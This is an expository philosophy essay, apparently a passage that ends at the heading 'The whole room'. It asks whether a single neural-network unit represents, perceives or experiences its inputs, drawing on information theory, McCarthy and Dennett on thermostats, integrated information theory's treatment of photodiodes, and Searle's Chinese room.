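# Does a neural-network unit perceive or represent its inputs?

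## What a unit computes, and what perceiving or representing would require

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which takes in several numbers or signals, combines them by a fixed rule and passes on one result. The units are steps in a computer program in an artificial network and nerve cells in a brain. Engineers and neuroscientists routinely describe units in mental terms, saying that a unit detects an edge, represents a face or sees something move. Whether these descriptions are literally true of anything so small is a question in the philosophy of mind. For artificial units, the question is unusual because nobody disputes the mechanism, which can be written in one line. The dispute is about what else must be true for a unit to represent or perceive its inputs.

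Because a unit's output depends on its inputs, the unit represents them in at least a very weak sense. Doing only arithmetic doesn't rule out representation. A nerve cell only does chemistry, and if that were enough to rule out representation, brains would have none either.

### The arithmetic

An artificial unit computes

y = f(w·x + b).

Here x is the list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. Their product w·x is the weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + …. If a weight is positive, the sum rises as its input rises; if it is negative, the sum falls; and if it is zero, the input has no effect. The bias b is a constant added to the sum, and the activation function f turns the result into the output y. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an artificial neuron this way and notes that mathematicians modelled it on the neurons of the human brain.

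The two versions of f that matter most here are the threshold function, also called the Heaviside function, and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The threshold function gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it is below. (Textbooks differ about a total of exactly zero.) *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says that a unit with this function "fires" when the weighted sum of its inputs passes the threshold −b. ReLU gives max(0, z) for a total z, so negative totals become 0 and positive ones stay the same.

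*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) includes a toy network with a unit simple enough to calculate by hand. The unit has two inputs, with weights 1 and −1, and no bias, so it computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2). If each input can only be 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
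| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit outputs 1 when the first input is on and the second is off. It outputs 0 for the other three pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from the 0 alone which of those pairs it received.

Information theory puts a number on this. Information in the technical sense is statistical dependence between two things, measured in bits, where one bit settles one even yes-or-no question. It implies neither meaning nor use. If the four input pairs are equally likely, the input contains 2 bits. The output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 the rest of the time, which gives it

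H(Y) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits.

Since the input completely determines y, all 0.81 bits are information about the input. The other 1.19 bits are lost. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) defines this loss as the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. For discrete inputs like these, it equals the input's bits minus the output's. The 0.81 bits is an average over the two outputs. A 1 identifies the input pair exactly and so provides the full 2 bits, while a 0 leaves three possible pairs and provides about 0.42.

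A function loses information unless it is one-to-one, and losses accumulate along a chain of functions, so a later unit that receives only y cannot recover what this unit lost. The figure of 0.81 also depends on how often each input occurs, as well as on the unit. If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they occur equally often, the output carries one bit, which is all the information in the inputs. If the two values in each input always match, the same unit always outputs 0, which carries no information.

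Inferring a unit's input from its output also requires knowing the function it computes. The units ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) each output 1 in only one of the four cases, and each output carries 0.81 bits about the input. But a 1 from the first means that the input was (1, 0), from the second (0, 1), and from the third (1, 1), and the digit itself doesn't show which unit produced it. The statistical dependence between input and output exists whether or not anybody knows of it. Someone who doesn't already have the function, however, must see enough inputs paired with their outputs to work it out before inferring the input from the output.

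*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. Unlike someone with the key, the next layer of a network has no knowledge of the function that produced its inputs, but training has adjusted its weights to suit them. Theories of representation differ on whether this fit can serve as a key.

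### "Fixed" and "input"

The phrase "a fixed function of its inputs" has more than one meaning, and people sometimes switch between meanings when arguing about units.

A fixed function here means a rule that does not change while the unit is in use. Units get their rules in different ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of ReLU(x1 − x2) by hand. In ordinary machine learning, as Subwiki's *Artificial neuron* describes it, designers choose the network's layout and activation function, and a training procedure then finds the weights by minimising error on examples. Once the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, the same x always gives the same y. Evolution shaped the responses of the cells in a frog's eye.

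Three units with these three histories could compute exactly the same function, but philosophers disagree about whether they would represent the same things. According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on what that state, or the mechanism that uses it, was selected to do. An evolved unit and a hand-written one could then represent different things even if they always produced the same outputs. Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, doubts that history is always the right place to look, because a scientist explaining how a mechanism works now may not need it. Either way, knowing that a unit computes a fixed function doesn't settle what it represents, since units that compute the same function can differ in the respects that matter on these theories.

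"Input" can mean either the numbers that reach the unit or the thing in the world that caused them. Philosophers call the numbers the proximal stimulus and their cause the distal stimulus. If x1 and x2 are brightness readings from two neighbouring points in a camera, the pair (1, 0) may come from the edge of a table, a shadow, a line on a poster or a sensor stuck at 1, and the unit's output is the same in every case. The philosopher Tyler Burge makes the corresponding point about eyes in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), arguing that the same pattern of firing in the retina is compatible with many different physical causes. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sets out his argument at length.

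"Does the unit represent its inputs?" is two questions, whether it represents the pair of numbers and whether it represents the edge. Facts about information don't settle which it represents because, as Egan observes, every link in the causal chain from a cat, through the cat-like pattern on the retina, to some state in the brain stands in the right sort of relation to that state. Vision scientists usually take the state to represent the cat, because they want to explain how an animal gets about among objects, and patterns on the retina do little to explain that.

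### Being about something

The general name for the property in dispute is intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that a mental state has it when the state is about, or stands for, an object, a property or a situation. The term has no special connection to intending to act. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. He also found it an odd relation. A person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist, whereas one thing can cause another only if both exist. This is a reason to doubt that representation is the same as the dependence of output on input, since that dependence is causal and can only relate things that exist.

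A printed word is about something only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and contrast it with original intentionality, which does not depend on an interpreter. A unit can easily have derived intentionality, since someone only has to label it "edge detector" and read it accordingly. It is harder to say whether a unit could have original intentionality. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* grants that original intentionality is hard to conceive of without mentality. But it also notes that some philosophers hope to ground intentionality in causal patterns that are not themselves mental, and that if they succeed, things without minds could have it.

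Any claim of representation involves a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, and the content is what that state represents, or how it represents things as being. Egan illustrates the difference with an adding machine. One mapping takes the machine's physical states to numerals, and a second takes the numerals to numbers. All the causation is between physical states, and the machine adds because, under these mappings, the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. A unit on a chip has the same structure. Voltages realise the value y = 1, and that value may have a content. Egan distinguishes two kinds of content it might have, a mathematical one (the value of this function for these arguments) and a cognitive one (there is an edge here).

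A state with content is accurate under some condition, and most theorists require that it could also occur when that condition fails, in which case it misrepresents. If y = 1 means only "x1 is on and x2 is off", it is never wrong as long as the hardware works. But if it means "there is an edge here", it is wrong when a stuck sensor produces y = 1 and there is no edge. Only the richer reading allows for this kind of error, and we can't use the arithmetic to justify that reading because it is the same on both. Egan notes the general connection: if a theory doesn't determine which specific content a state has, it doesn't determine when the state would be mistaken.

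Egan concludes that the vehicles are real, but that the choice of cognitive content depends partly on what the scientist is trying to explain. In her view, the mathematics of the mechanism, together with the facts about what normally varies with what, already accounts for the system's successes and failures, and talk of edges is a helpful gloss. Burge thinks this kind of view gets the science wrong. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he argues that perceptual psychology uses representational content in its most basic explanations, and that content needs no further justification. The main question is whether mentioning accuracy and error explains anything that a complete description of the mechanism and its surroundings would not. Burge has a strong case for a whole visual system, since vision scientists try to explain why people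 see correctly in some conditions and fall for illusions in others. It is hard to see what mentioning accuracy and error would add to the explanation of ReLU(x1 − x2) on its own.

### Perceiving, understanding, experiencing

Perceiving requires more than representing. Burge distinguishes perception from registration, a reliable response to a stimulus that falls short of perception. An amoeba's sensitivity to light is a standard example of registration. A perceptual state picks out particular things in the surroundings and attributes properties to them, accurately or inaccurately. Its function, in Burge's phrase, is "to get something right, not to get something done". For Burge, the transition from registration to perception is marked by perceptual constancy, the capacity to track one property of an object, such as its size, while the stimulation from the object varies. Burge attributes perception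 to the whole animal, even though the processes that produce it occur in the animal's parts and no perceiver carries them out. If that is correct, a unit could contribute to perception without perceiving anything.

Understanding has no agreed definition, but it involves at least grasping what a content means, in a way that shows in what one can infer from it and do with it. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound alone. The person has stored the phrase intact and can retrieve it, but cannot yet respond to what it means. Experience is different from understanding. A state is an experience if there is something it is like for its subject to be in it.

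Representation and conscious experience can each occur without the other. Patients with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, have visual representations that can shape their behaviour without being conscious. Burge holds that pains and tickles are the reverse case, since they are certainly conscious but are not, in themselves, accurate or inaccurate. Two people might also both correctly see the same fire engine as red but differ in how the red looks to them. Even if a unit represents its inputs, we would therefore need a separate argument for each further claim that it perceives, understands or experiences anything.

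### Information, usability and use

Whether a unit represents its inputs has no single answer as long as people mean different things by "represent". Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort the existing definitions into three levels rather than choosing one.

On Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. "Any (non-constant) function of some data" therefore represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. ReLU(x1 − x2) easily meets this standard. With a bias of −1, it becomes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), which gives 0 for all four pairs and so represents nothing. Machine-learning researchers often use "represent" in this sense, which lets them compare the mathematical properties of different layers without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it makes the answer to the title question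 trivial, because the unit represents its inputs just by having an output that varies with them.

Level 2 adds that the information must be usable, meaning that it bears on some goal of the system and is in a format that a later process could exploit. Information can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A rat looking for food in a maze may have states that carry easily read information about the texture of the walls, which does not help it. The output of the retina contains information about which object is in view, which matters to the animal, but only elaborate further processing can extract it. Researchers commonly test for a usable format by checking whether a simple decoder that takes a weighted sum can recover the property.

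The two levels also differ on whether losing 1.19 bits makes the unit just a worse representation of its input. On Level 1 it does, because processing can at best preserve the information in the input, and the unit discards more than half of it. On Level 2 the same unit may be an improvement, because it makes "first on, second off" available in a single number to anything that uses it.

At Level 3 the system must use the state, and the evidence for this comes from interventions. The fusiform face area in the human brain responds to faces. It counts as a representation of faces at this level because stimulating it electrically produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. With an artificial unit, an experimenter can easily set y to 1 and see what changes downstream. If every later weight on y is zero, nothing will change, because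 the system doesn't use the output, even though it is informative and easy to read.

By "user", Baker and colleagues mean only the process or entity that the state feeds into and that performs the task. This may be the next layer, the whole animal or occasionally an outsider, so it need not be an observer inside the machine. They also insist that the levels are tools for different jobs, and they don't rank them. Still, when they polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it is consistent with the suspicion that many researchers who show a correlation have something stronger in mind.

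The main thing Level 1 cannot explain is error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet it carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, and Level 1 takes nothing else into account. The same problem arises for the camera unit with the stuck sensor. Its output depends statistically on there being either an edge or a stuck sensor, so on Level 1 it represents that disjunction without error. Such disjunctions are a well-known problem for theories of content.

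The same permissiveness causes other problems. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, so on Level 1 it represents all of them at once. Level 1 also has trouble with imagined and hallucinated things, because there is no state of the world for the internal state to be a function of. And since statistical dependence runs both ways, causes represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes, and a green leaf represents last month's sunshine. Level 1 therefore fails the philosopher William Ramsey's condition, cited by Egan, that a theory of representation should not count clearly non-representational things as representations.

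Levels 2 and 3 allow for error by adding a task or a user for which the state can be wrong. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If the task of the brain area involved is to find other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake, whereas on Level 1 it would count as a correct response to "face or outlet". On Level 3, one starts from an actual mistake, such as a robot hand closing on empty air, and works back to the internal state that had the effect an object would have had. Both methods rest on assumptions. Somebody has to say what the task is, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about that. They also concede that showing a state to be causally active does not by itself establish its content. The problem is harder for a single unit. Outside its network, ReLU(x1 − x2) has no task and no user, so whether its output of 1 could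 ever be a mistake depends on what the unit is connected to.

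## The thermostat and the photodiode

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. In the simple version that McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes, it turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when the room is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. If T is the temperature, S the setting and H the threshold function, the command to switch on is

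y = H(S − T − 1).

This is an artificial unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, as in the toy unit ReLU(x1 − x2), and a bias of −1. A second unit, H(T − S − 1), gives the command to switch off. With the setting at 20 degrees and the room at 20.5, both units output 0, and whether the heat is on depends on whether the room was last too cold or too hot. The commands are a fixed function of the current temperature and setting, but the state of the heating also depends on which command was given last.

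### Three beliefs and a goal

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that it has the goal that the room should be OK. An observer states these beliefs in sentences of the observer's own language, and nothing in the thermostat has to resemble those sentences. McCarthy tests the ascribed beliefs as a set. They should be consistent and change sensibly with new observations, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The observer should also ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour calls for, and so none to a stone. The thermostat passes this test, though McCarthy admits that engineers can understand it perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, and that he defends the ascription "partly as a provocation".

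McCarthy does find some use for ascribing beliefs to thermostats. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs describe them all. Ascribing beliefs also helps in finding faults. When the upstairs of his house overheated, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept the downstairs controller from turning off the flow of hot water.

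On this account, a thermostat can be wrong. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft reply to critics, McCarthy (1980) gives the example of telling a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The thermostat responds correctly to the air around its sensor, so its state is mistaken only if it is about the room. The physics is the same on either reading, as it was for the camera unit with the stuck sensor. McCarthy chooses the reading that helps someone predict or repair the device. For the same reason, he would say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace. On the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three levels, which requires that the system use the state, cutting the wires would end the representation.

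McCarthy ascribes very little else to the thermostat. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs, and it can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold".

John Searle thought that even this attributed belief far too readily. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he argues that we describe thermostats in mental terms only as a metaphor, because tools extend our own purposes. Real beliefs, he says, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and the "hunk of metal on the wall" could not have beliefs of any of these kinds. Searle also thinks that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs cannot explain how minds differ from everything else. He acknowledges that he is asserting without argument that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and he treats any theory that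 denies this as refuted.

The list of nervous and dogmatic beliefs isn't very persuasive, because it describes human belief, and a simpler state might still be true or false. The complaint that belief becomes too easy to ascribe is better, but Searle overstates McCarthy's claim. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to most machines capable of solving problems, while Searle's list of believers includes the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy replied that belief is worth ascribing only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. He compared including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, because nobody needs a number system to deal with sets that small, but a theory of number that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

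The remaining dispute is whether having a belief can depend on an observer. Searle insists that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must be intrinsic to them. McCarthy's test depends on what the observer knows, so ascribing beliefs to a thermostat may be useful to a child and pointless to a heating engineer. We don't normally think that whether our neighbours believe something depends on the observer.

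### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett tried to keep the connection with prediction while making belief an objective matter. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, to be a believer in the fullest sense is just to be a system that this third strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

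Dennett himself points out that the intentional strategy gains us nothing when applied to a lectern. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. He also considers Robert Nozick's objection that if Martians could predict every human movement from particle physics, we might be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of finger and voice, all with much the same effect on the market, and only the intentional description groups them together.

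*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" on intentional explanations. An animal seeking food meets the condition because it does so in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A particular thermostat seems to fail it, because one mechanical explanation covers everything the thermostat does. The class of all thermostats does a little better, because their mechanisms differ, but the design stance also describes exactly what they have in common.

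Dennett calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case and explains why its states have so little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The most we can say is that it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. With a different sensor and output device, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat's state is about a particular boiler, that is only because someone has attached it to that boiler.

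Dennett then imagines adding to the device. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses and buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more possible causes and more effects. It also makes the system harder to use for another job, because controls designed around shivering people and fuel prices would be of little use for running a train. Fewer interpretations fit its states, until only one is left in practice, though others are always possible in principle. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. In his view, even the simple thermostat represents the world, but its representation is undemanding, while a person's is extremely demanding.

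The same arithmetic, S − T − 1, can be about temperature in one system and brightness in another. Dennett holds that an internal feature counts as a representation only because it helps control a whole system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts. On this view, a network unit would get its content from the system around it, and richer wiring elsewhere could make that content more specific without changing the unit's weights. I am more confident in this view than in Dennett's claim that predictability is all that belief requires, and the view doesn't depend on that claim.

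### Receptors in the skin

Kathleen Akins argued in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* (1996) that living sensors are worse thermometers than a strip of metal. She was arguing against a traditional view of the senses, which the lecture slides *What is Represented in the Brain?* break down into several assumptions. On this view, a sensory signal correlates reliably with what it represents. Relations among signals also preserve relations among the things they represent, so a signal for 30 degrees falls between those for 20 and 40. The senses are also assumed to be servile, meaning that they register what is there without adding any interpretation.

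The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, as well as pain receptors for extreme heat and extreme cold. At a constant temperature, a warm or cold receptor fires at a steady rate. This rate peaks at a certain temperature and falls off on either side, so the same rate can correspond to two different temperatures. When the skin warms, a warm receptor's firing rate jumps, with a larger jump for a larger change, and then settles at the steady rate for the new temperature. When the skin cools, the rate drops before it recovers. Cold receptors do the reverse. The density of warm and cold receptors also varies over the body, so the same object produces a different overall signal depending on where it touches.

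A simple demonstration shows this result. If someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same tepid water, the water feels colder to the hand that was in the warm water. We would consider a thermometer faulty if its reading depended in this way on the water it had been in before.

Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they respond to how things affect the organism, but she doesn't consider them badly made. An animal needs a warning before heat damages its skin, and it often needs to know whether its temperature is rising or falling more than it needs to know the exact temperature. It would have to reason further from an accurate reading before it could act on it. A bacterium swimming through a chemical similarly needs to detect whether the concentration is rising or falling, and can do without the exact amount.

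A thermostat is somewhat narcissistic too, because "too cold" is relative to its setting. The servile instrument is the thermometer inside it. With the setting held fixed, the thermostat's commands depend only on the present temperature, but the receptor's firing also depends on the recent past, and the signal from a patch of skin also depends on where the patch is. The receptor may still compute a fixed function, but not of temperature alone.

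A warm receptor's signal is unreliable if it means "the skin here is at 34 degrees", but it is right much more often if it means something like "this patch is warming fast". Akins suspects that some sensory signals aren't about anything in the usual sense, but her examples may only show that theorists have assigned the wrong contents. However, if we choose a content to match whatever makes a sensor respond, we can count almost any sensor as accurate, and a content chosen that way explains nothing.

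A better way to choose is to look at the consumer, the later part of the system that uses the signal. Akins also objects that nervous systems often adjust their own sensors, as when feedback changes how muscle spindles respond to the stretching of a muscle. The same firing then means different things at different times, and a consumer can interpret the firing only if it also responds to the adjustment. Akins sees little evidence that all sensory systems can decode their own responses. *What is Represented in the Brain?* replies that a detector with adjustable sensitivity is still a detector, provided that its consumer takes the adjustment into account. That seems right, but whether a given consumer does so has to be checked case by case.

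### What it might be like to be a thermostat

None of this settles whether a thermostat has any experience. David Chalmers takes this up in a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) that he labels speculation. He considers the idea that experience accompanies all information, where information means only a state selected from a space of possible states. His thermostat has three such states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action, so on this view a different experience would accompany each. Chalmers suggests that these would be something like an "unarticulated 'flash' of experience", without thought or concepts, and with less structure than even a field of black, white or grey.

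His main reason is continuity. Dogs and mice seem to be conscious. Lizards, fish and slugs make progressively fewer distinctions, so their experience is plausibly simpler too. Chalmers cannot find a point at which experience should disappear while perception continues. The simplest perceptual systems would then have the simplest experience, and a thermostat is about as simple as a perceptual system gets. If experience instead appeared only at some level of complexity, a system with n parts would lack it and one with n + 1 parts would have it, and any choice of n looks arbitrary. Chalmers also thinks that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, and the other known fundamental features are found in simple things everywhere.

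He answers the usual reasons for scoffing. We understand everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience, but he thinks we could one day understand a brain the same way. We can build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in, but parents don't put it into a baby's brain as a separate ingredient either.

Chalmers says that of all the ideas in the book, those in this chapter are the most likely to be entirely wrong. He suggests that it may be better to say that experiences are associated with a thermostat than that the thermostat has them, and that simple systems might have only some precursor of experience. He doesn't know whether a thermostat would have any experience while it stayed in one state, or only while it was changing. The proposal also implies an awkwardly large number of experiences, since any physical system contains many slightly different sets of information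 states. He is much less confident that experience is everywhere than he is of his broader view that it obeys laws of its own.

In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers compares a thermostat with a small neural network. Each takes an input, applies a quick nonlinear transformation and gives an output. If a network of five units can serve as a model of consciousness, he asks, why not a network of one? But he doesn't think either model explains experience, because neither explains why such processing should be accompanied by experience. Adding more units would better explain what the network can do, but it still wouldn't explain why experience accompanies the processing.

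The continuity argument depends on there being no obvious property that a mouse has and a thermostat lacks. Integrated information theory is an attempt to identify such a property.

### The photodiode and integrated information

Giulio Tononi, who first proposed the theory in 2004, compares a person looking at a blank screen with a photodiode, a device whose current depends on the light that reaches it. Both can tell whether the screen is on. The photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information if they are equally likely. The person who sees a lit screen has also ruled out a blue screen, a chequered one, and every frame of every possible film. Tononi argues that this is why the person sees light and the photodiode does not. The photodiode's state only separates "this" from "not this". The F and G of Dennett's thermostat raise the same problem.

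A camera with a million photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so it can carry a million bits, but no photodiode affects any other. If someone cut the sensor into a million pieces, each would work as before. Tononi concluded that a large number of bits isn't enough for consciousness, and that the information must belong to the system as a whole. He called the amount of such information Φ (phi). Later presentations of the theory start from axioms, which are claims about experience that its proponents consider self-evident. *Integrated information theory* lists five: intrinsic existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion.

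To calculate Φ in the original version, we divide the system into two parts, A and B. We set A's outputs at random and measure how many bits B's resulting state carries about them, then do the same in the other direction and add the two figures:

EI(A ↔ B) = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A).

We measure the effective information (EI) across every possible division of the system, then find the weakest division after correcting for the sizes of the parts. Φ is the EI across that division. The camera's Φ is 0 because a cut between its photodiodes breaks no connection.

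A photodiode made of a light sensor and a switch that copies the sensor's state can be divided in only one way. If the sensor is set at random, the switch carries 1 bit of information about it, but if the switch is set at random, the sensor carries none. Φ is the sum, 1 + 0 = 1 bit. In 2008 Tononi accepted that a photodiode is therefore not completely unconscious. Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* gives thermostats and photodiodes as examples of simple systems with a small but nonzero Φ.

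The answer changed in 2014, when Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published a third version of the theory. They now required a system to be integrated in both directions, so they tested each division by cutting the connections one way at a time. In the photodiode, nothing runs from the switch back to the sensor, so cutting the connections in that direction changes nothing and Φ is 0. They also described a "minimally conscious" photodiode with a positive Φ, in which a second element remembers the detector's last state and feeds back to it. A fourth version, published in 2023, measures information differently but still requires influence in both directions.

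The same reasoning applies to every purely feedforward network, where signals never return to an earlier unit. If we split the network into its first layer and all later layers, no connection runs from the later layers back to the first, so cutting the connections in that direction changes nothing. Since Φ is measured at the cut that makes the least difference, it is 0 regardless of the network's size or performance. A single unit such as ReLU(x1 − x2) also has a Φ of 0 because it has no connection back to itself and so can't influence its own later states.

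This result is about physical causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. To score an artificial network, one would have to analyse the chip that runs it. The chip may contain feedback even if the network doesn't, and it may have very little integration even if the network is full of feedback.

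This leads to a serious objection, which Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues called the unfolding argument in 2019. Over a limited time, a feedforward network can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a network with feedback. The two systems would give the same reports about what they saw, yet the theory could count one as conscious and the other as not. Since experiments on consciousness rely on reports and other behaviour, they argued, no experiment could show that the theory was right about this. Defenders can answer that the theory is based on evidence from human brains and extended from there, but that makes its claim about a photodiode a very long extrapolation.

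Scott Aaronson's main objection is closer to Searle's. He showed that devices that only run simple checks on strings of bits could have an arbitrarily large Φ, and so, according to the theory, would be more conscious than people. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be conscious, and argued that our intuitions about grids are a poor guide. Aaronson thinks a theory of consciousness has to get the clear cases right before we should trust it on the unclear ones. I think that is fair, because the theory's support comes from what seems evident to us about experience, and it is odd to trust intuition only there.

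Calculating Φ is also infeasible for anything like a brain, because a system of just 300 elements can be divided in two in about 10^90 ways.

Researchers therefore test predictions about the brain that Tononi and his colleagues derive less directly from the theory. The largest such test, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025, compared the theory's predictions with those of global neuronal workspace theory, according to which content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at images. Activity in the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as integrated information theorists had predicted, but the sustained synchronisation they had also predicted there did not appear. Some of the predictions of global neuronal workspace theory also failed.

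The theory remains disputed. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 that called it pseudoscience, and critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where Tononi and colleagues replied. The Cogitate results weaken the charge somewhat, because a failed prediction shows that the theory makes predictions that can be tested. But those predictions were about where activity occurs in the human cortex and how long it lasts, and they didn't depend on the score the theory gives a photodiode.

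## Translation by rule: Searle's room and Morse code

One can also think of a unit as a translator that turns one kind of signal into another. ReLU(x1 − x2), for example, turns two brightness readings into a single number, and its rule works the same way whatever the numbers stand for. People can translate like this too. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers, each passing the results to someone nearby. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts the story among the forerunners of John Searle's thought experiment, the best-known argument about what this kind of rule-following leaves out.

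### The man in the room

In 1980 Searle was responding to supporters of what he calls strong AI, who held that programs written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood stories. A user could tell such a program that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, and then ask whether he ate it. The program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so, because the programmers had given it general information about restaurants.

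Searle tests the claim by imagining that he does the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, and there he knows what the words mean. He still understands no Chinese, even though he has everything that a computer running the same program has.

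Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument in numbered premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They have syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Human minds have contents. They have semantics, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.

Searle concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them. From a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, he infers that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could. It would have to do so by some means other than running a program.

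In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) complain that the third premise already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion, and they offer a parallel. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, he is producing electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, yet the room stays dark. Someone in the 1860s might have taken this to refute Maxwell, but the man was moving the magnet far too slowly for anyone to see the result. The Churchlands think the Chinese room may mislead us about meaning in the same way.

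Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols have none beyond triggering the program's next step. He also imagines getting bored in the room and treating the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shapes makes either reading the correct one. This is a good argument that shapes and rules alone don't fix a meaning, as we saw with the thermostat, whose arithmetic could equally be about temperature or brightness. The argument is weaker when applied to a running computer, because the computer is physically connected to other things.

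The man resembles a unit in how he handles the Chinese. He receives a shape, applies a fixed rule and passes on another shape, and the rule doesn't refer to what either shape means. He is otherwise a poor match, because he reads and understands his instructions, whereas a unit has none to read. He also carries out every step of the program, so in a computer he would be the central processor. A unit does much less, and Searle gave a person that smaller job only in a later version of the thought experiment.

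### The whole room

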